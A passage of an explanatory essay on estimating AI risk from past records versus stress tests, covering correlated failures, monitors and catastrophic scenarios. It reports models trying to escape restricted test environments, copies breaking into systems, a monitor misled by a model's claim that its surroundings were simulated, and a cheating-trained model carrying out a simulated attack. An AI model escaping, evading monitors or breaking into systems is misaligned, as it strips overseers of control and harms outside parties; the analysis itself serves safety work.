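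Models also change every few months, so an old model's record may not apply to a new model. Even two versions of the same model can differ. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Its alignment tests found only a small difference between the two, within the usual variation between training runs. The company released the version trained without the exercises because its employees found it much more usable. It now believes that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehavior.

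A developer can give less weight to an old record. In the example with the experts, counting each old session and failure as a quarter of a new one would change the estimate from 1 in 24 million to about 1 in 16 million, but the quarter is a guess. Running the same tests on every version is a better solution, and is far easier than repeating a vaccine trial.

Attackers are a more serious problem for base rates. They look for the weakest point in an AI model's safeguards, whereas the snow load on a roof doesn't depend on which beam is weakest. If someone posts a working attack online, the number of people who use it can rise 1,000-fold in a day even though the model hasn't changed. Past use is therefore a poor guide to deliberate misuse, and a stress test of what a determined attacker can achieve is more informative. This objection is much weaker for accidents, such as an agent deleting the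 wrong files.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together. Four of the seven break-ins hit one company that shared its name with the fictional target of an exercise, because four copies of Opus 4.7 made the same mistake. Those four runs are closer to one observation than to four. An average failure rate can hide this, just as an average default rate can hide that large companies get into trouble in the same recession. A model that averages one failure per million sessions might fail a few times every day, or not at all until a change to a popular website makes thousands of copies fail at once.

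Safeguards may have the same weakness. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

Suppose a model acts dangerously in 1 in 10,000 sessions (all figures here are invented). If its monitor fails independently and misses 1% of those sessions, one dangerous session per million goes undetected. If the same false belief makes both fail in 20% of the dangerous sessions, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, about 21 per million go undetected. Adding another safeguard of the same kind would help less than adding a different kind, as with two shutdown valves on one pipe.

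### Base rates and catastrophes

Some failures could be so harmful that a developer cannot wait to see how often they happen. Until one happens, a high risk and a low risk can produce the same clean record. By the 3/n rule, a billion sessions without a catastrophe would still be compatible with three in the next billion. Developers therefore have a strong reason to rely on stress tests. If a model takes a catastrophic action in any plausible scenario, the developer should fix or withhold it, as an engineer rejects a beam that cannot carry the design load.

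The rate of smaller failures may not predict the rate of large ones. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos 5 tried to escape from a restricted test environment in 59% of runs, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 70%. Anthropic also recreated, in simplified form, a real attack in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of eight released Claude models carried out the simulated attack, so the rate of escape attempts would have been a poor guide to this more serious failure. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

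But developers still have to decide what to work on first. People can invent dangerous scenarios faster than anyone can fix them, and a long enough search will probably find a failure in any model. Suppose two scenarios lead to the same disaster (again with invented numbers). A model fails 40% of the time in the first, which arises once in ten billion sessions, and 2% of the time in the second, which arises once in ten million. In a billion sessions, the first would cause 0.04 disasters on average and the second would cause 2. The second is therefore more urgent, even though the model fails less often when tested on it. This ranking would hold even if one of the two frequencies were wrong by a factor of ten.

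Developers can also measure how often dangerous conditions arise without waiting for a disaster. They could use ordinary logs to count how many agents face an impossible task while holding passwords to live systems. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in actual use.

The reply is convincing about priorities but much less convincing about releasing a model. The estimate for the first scenario is low only because its conditions are rare, and an attacker who learned about the scenario could create those conditions on purpose.
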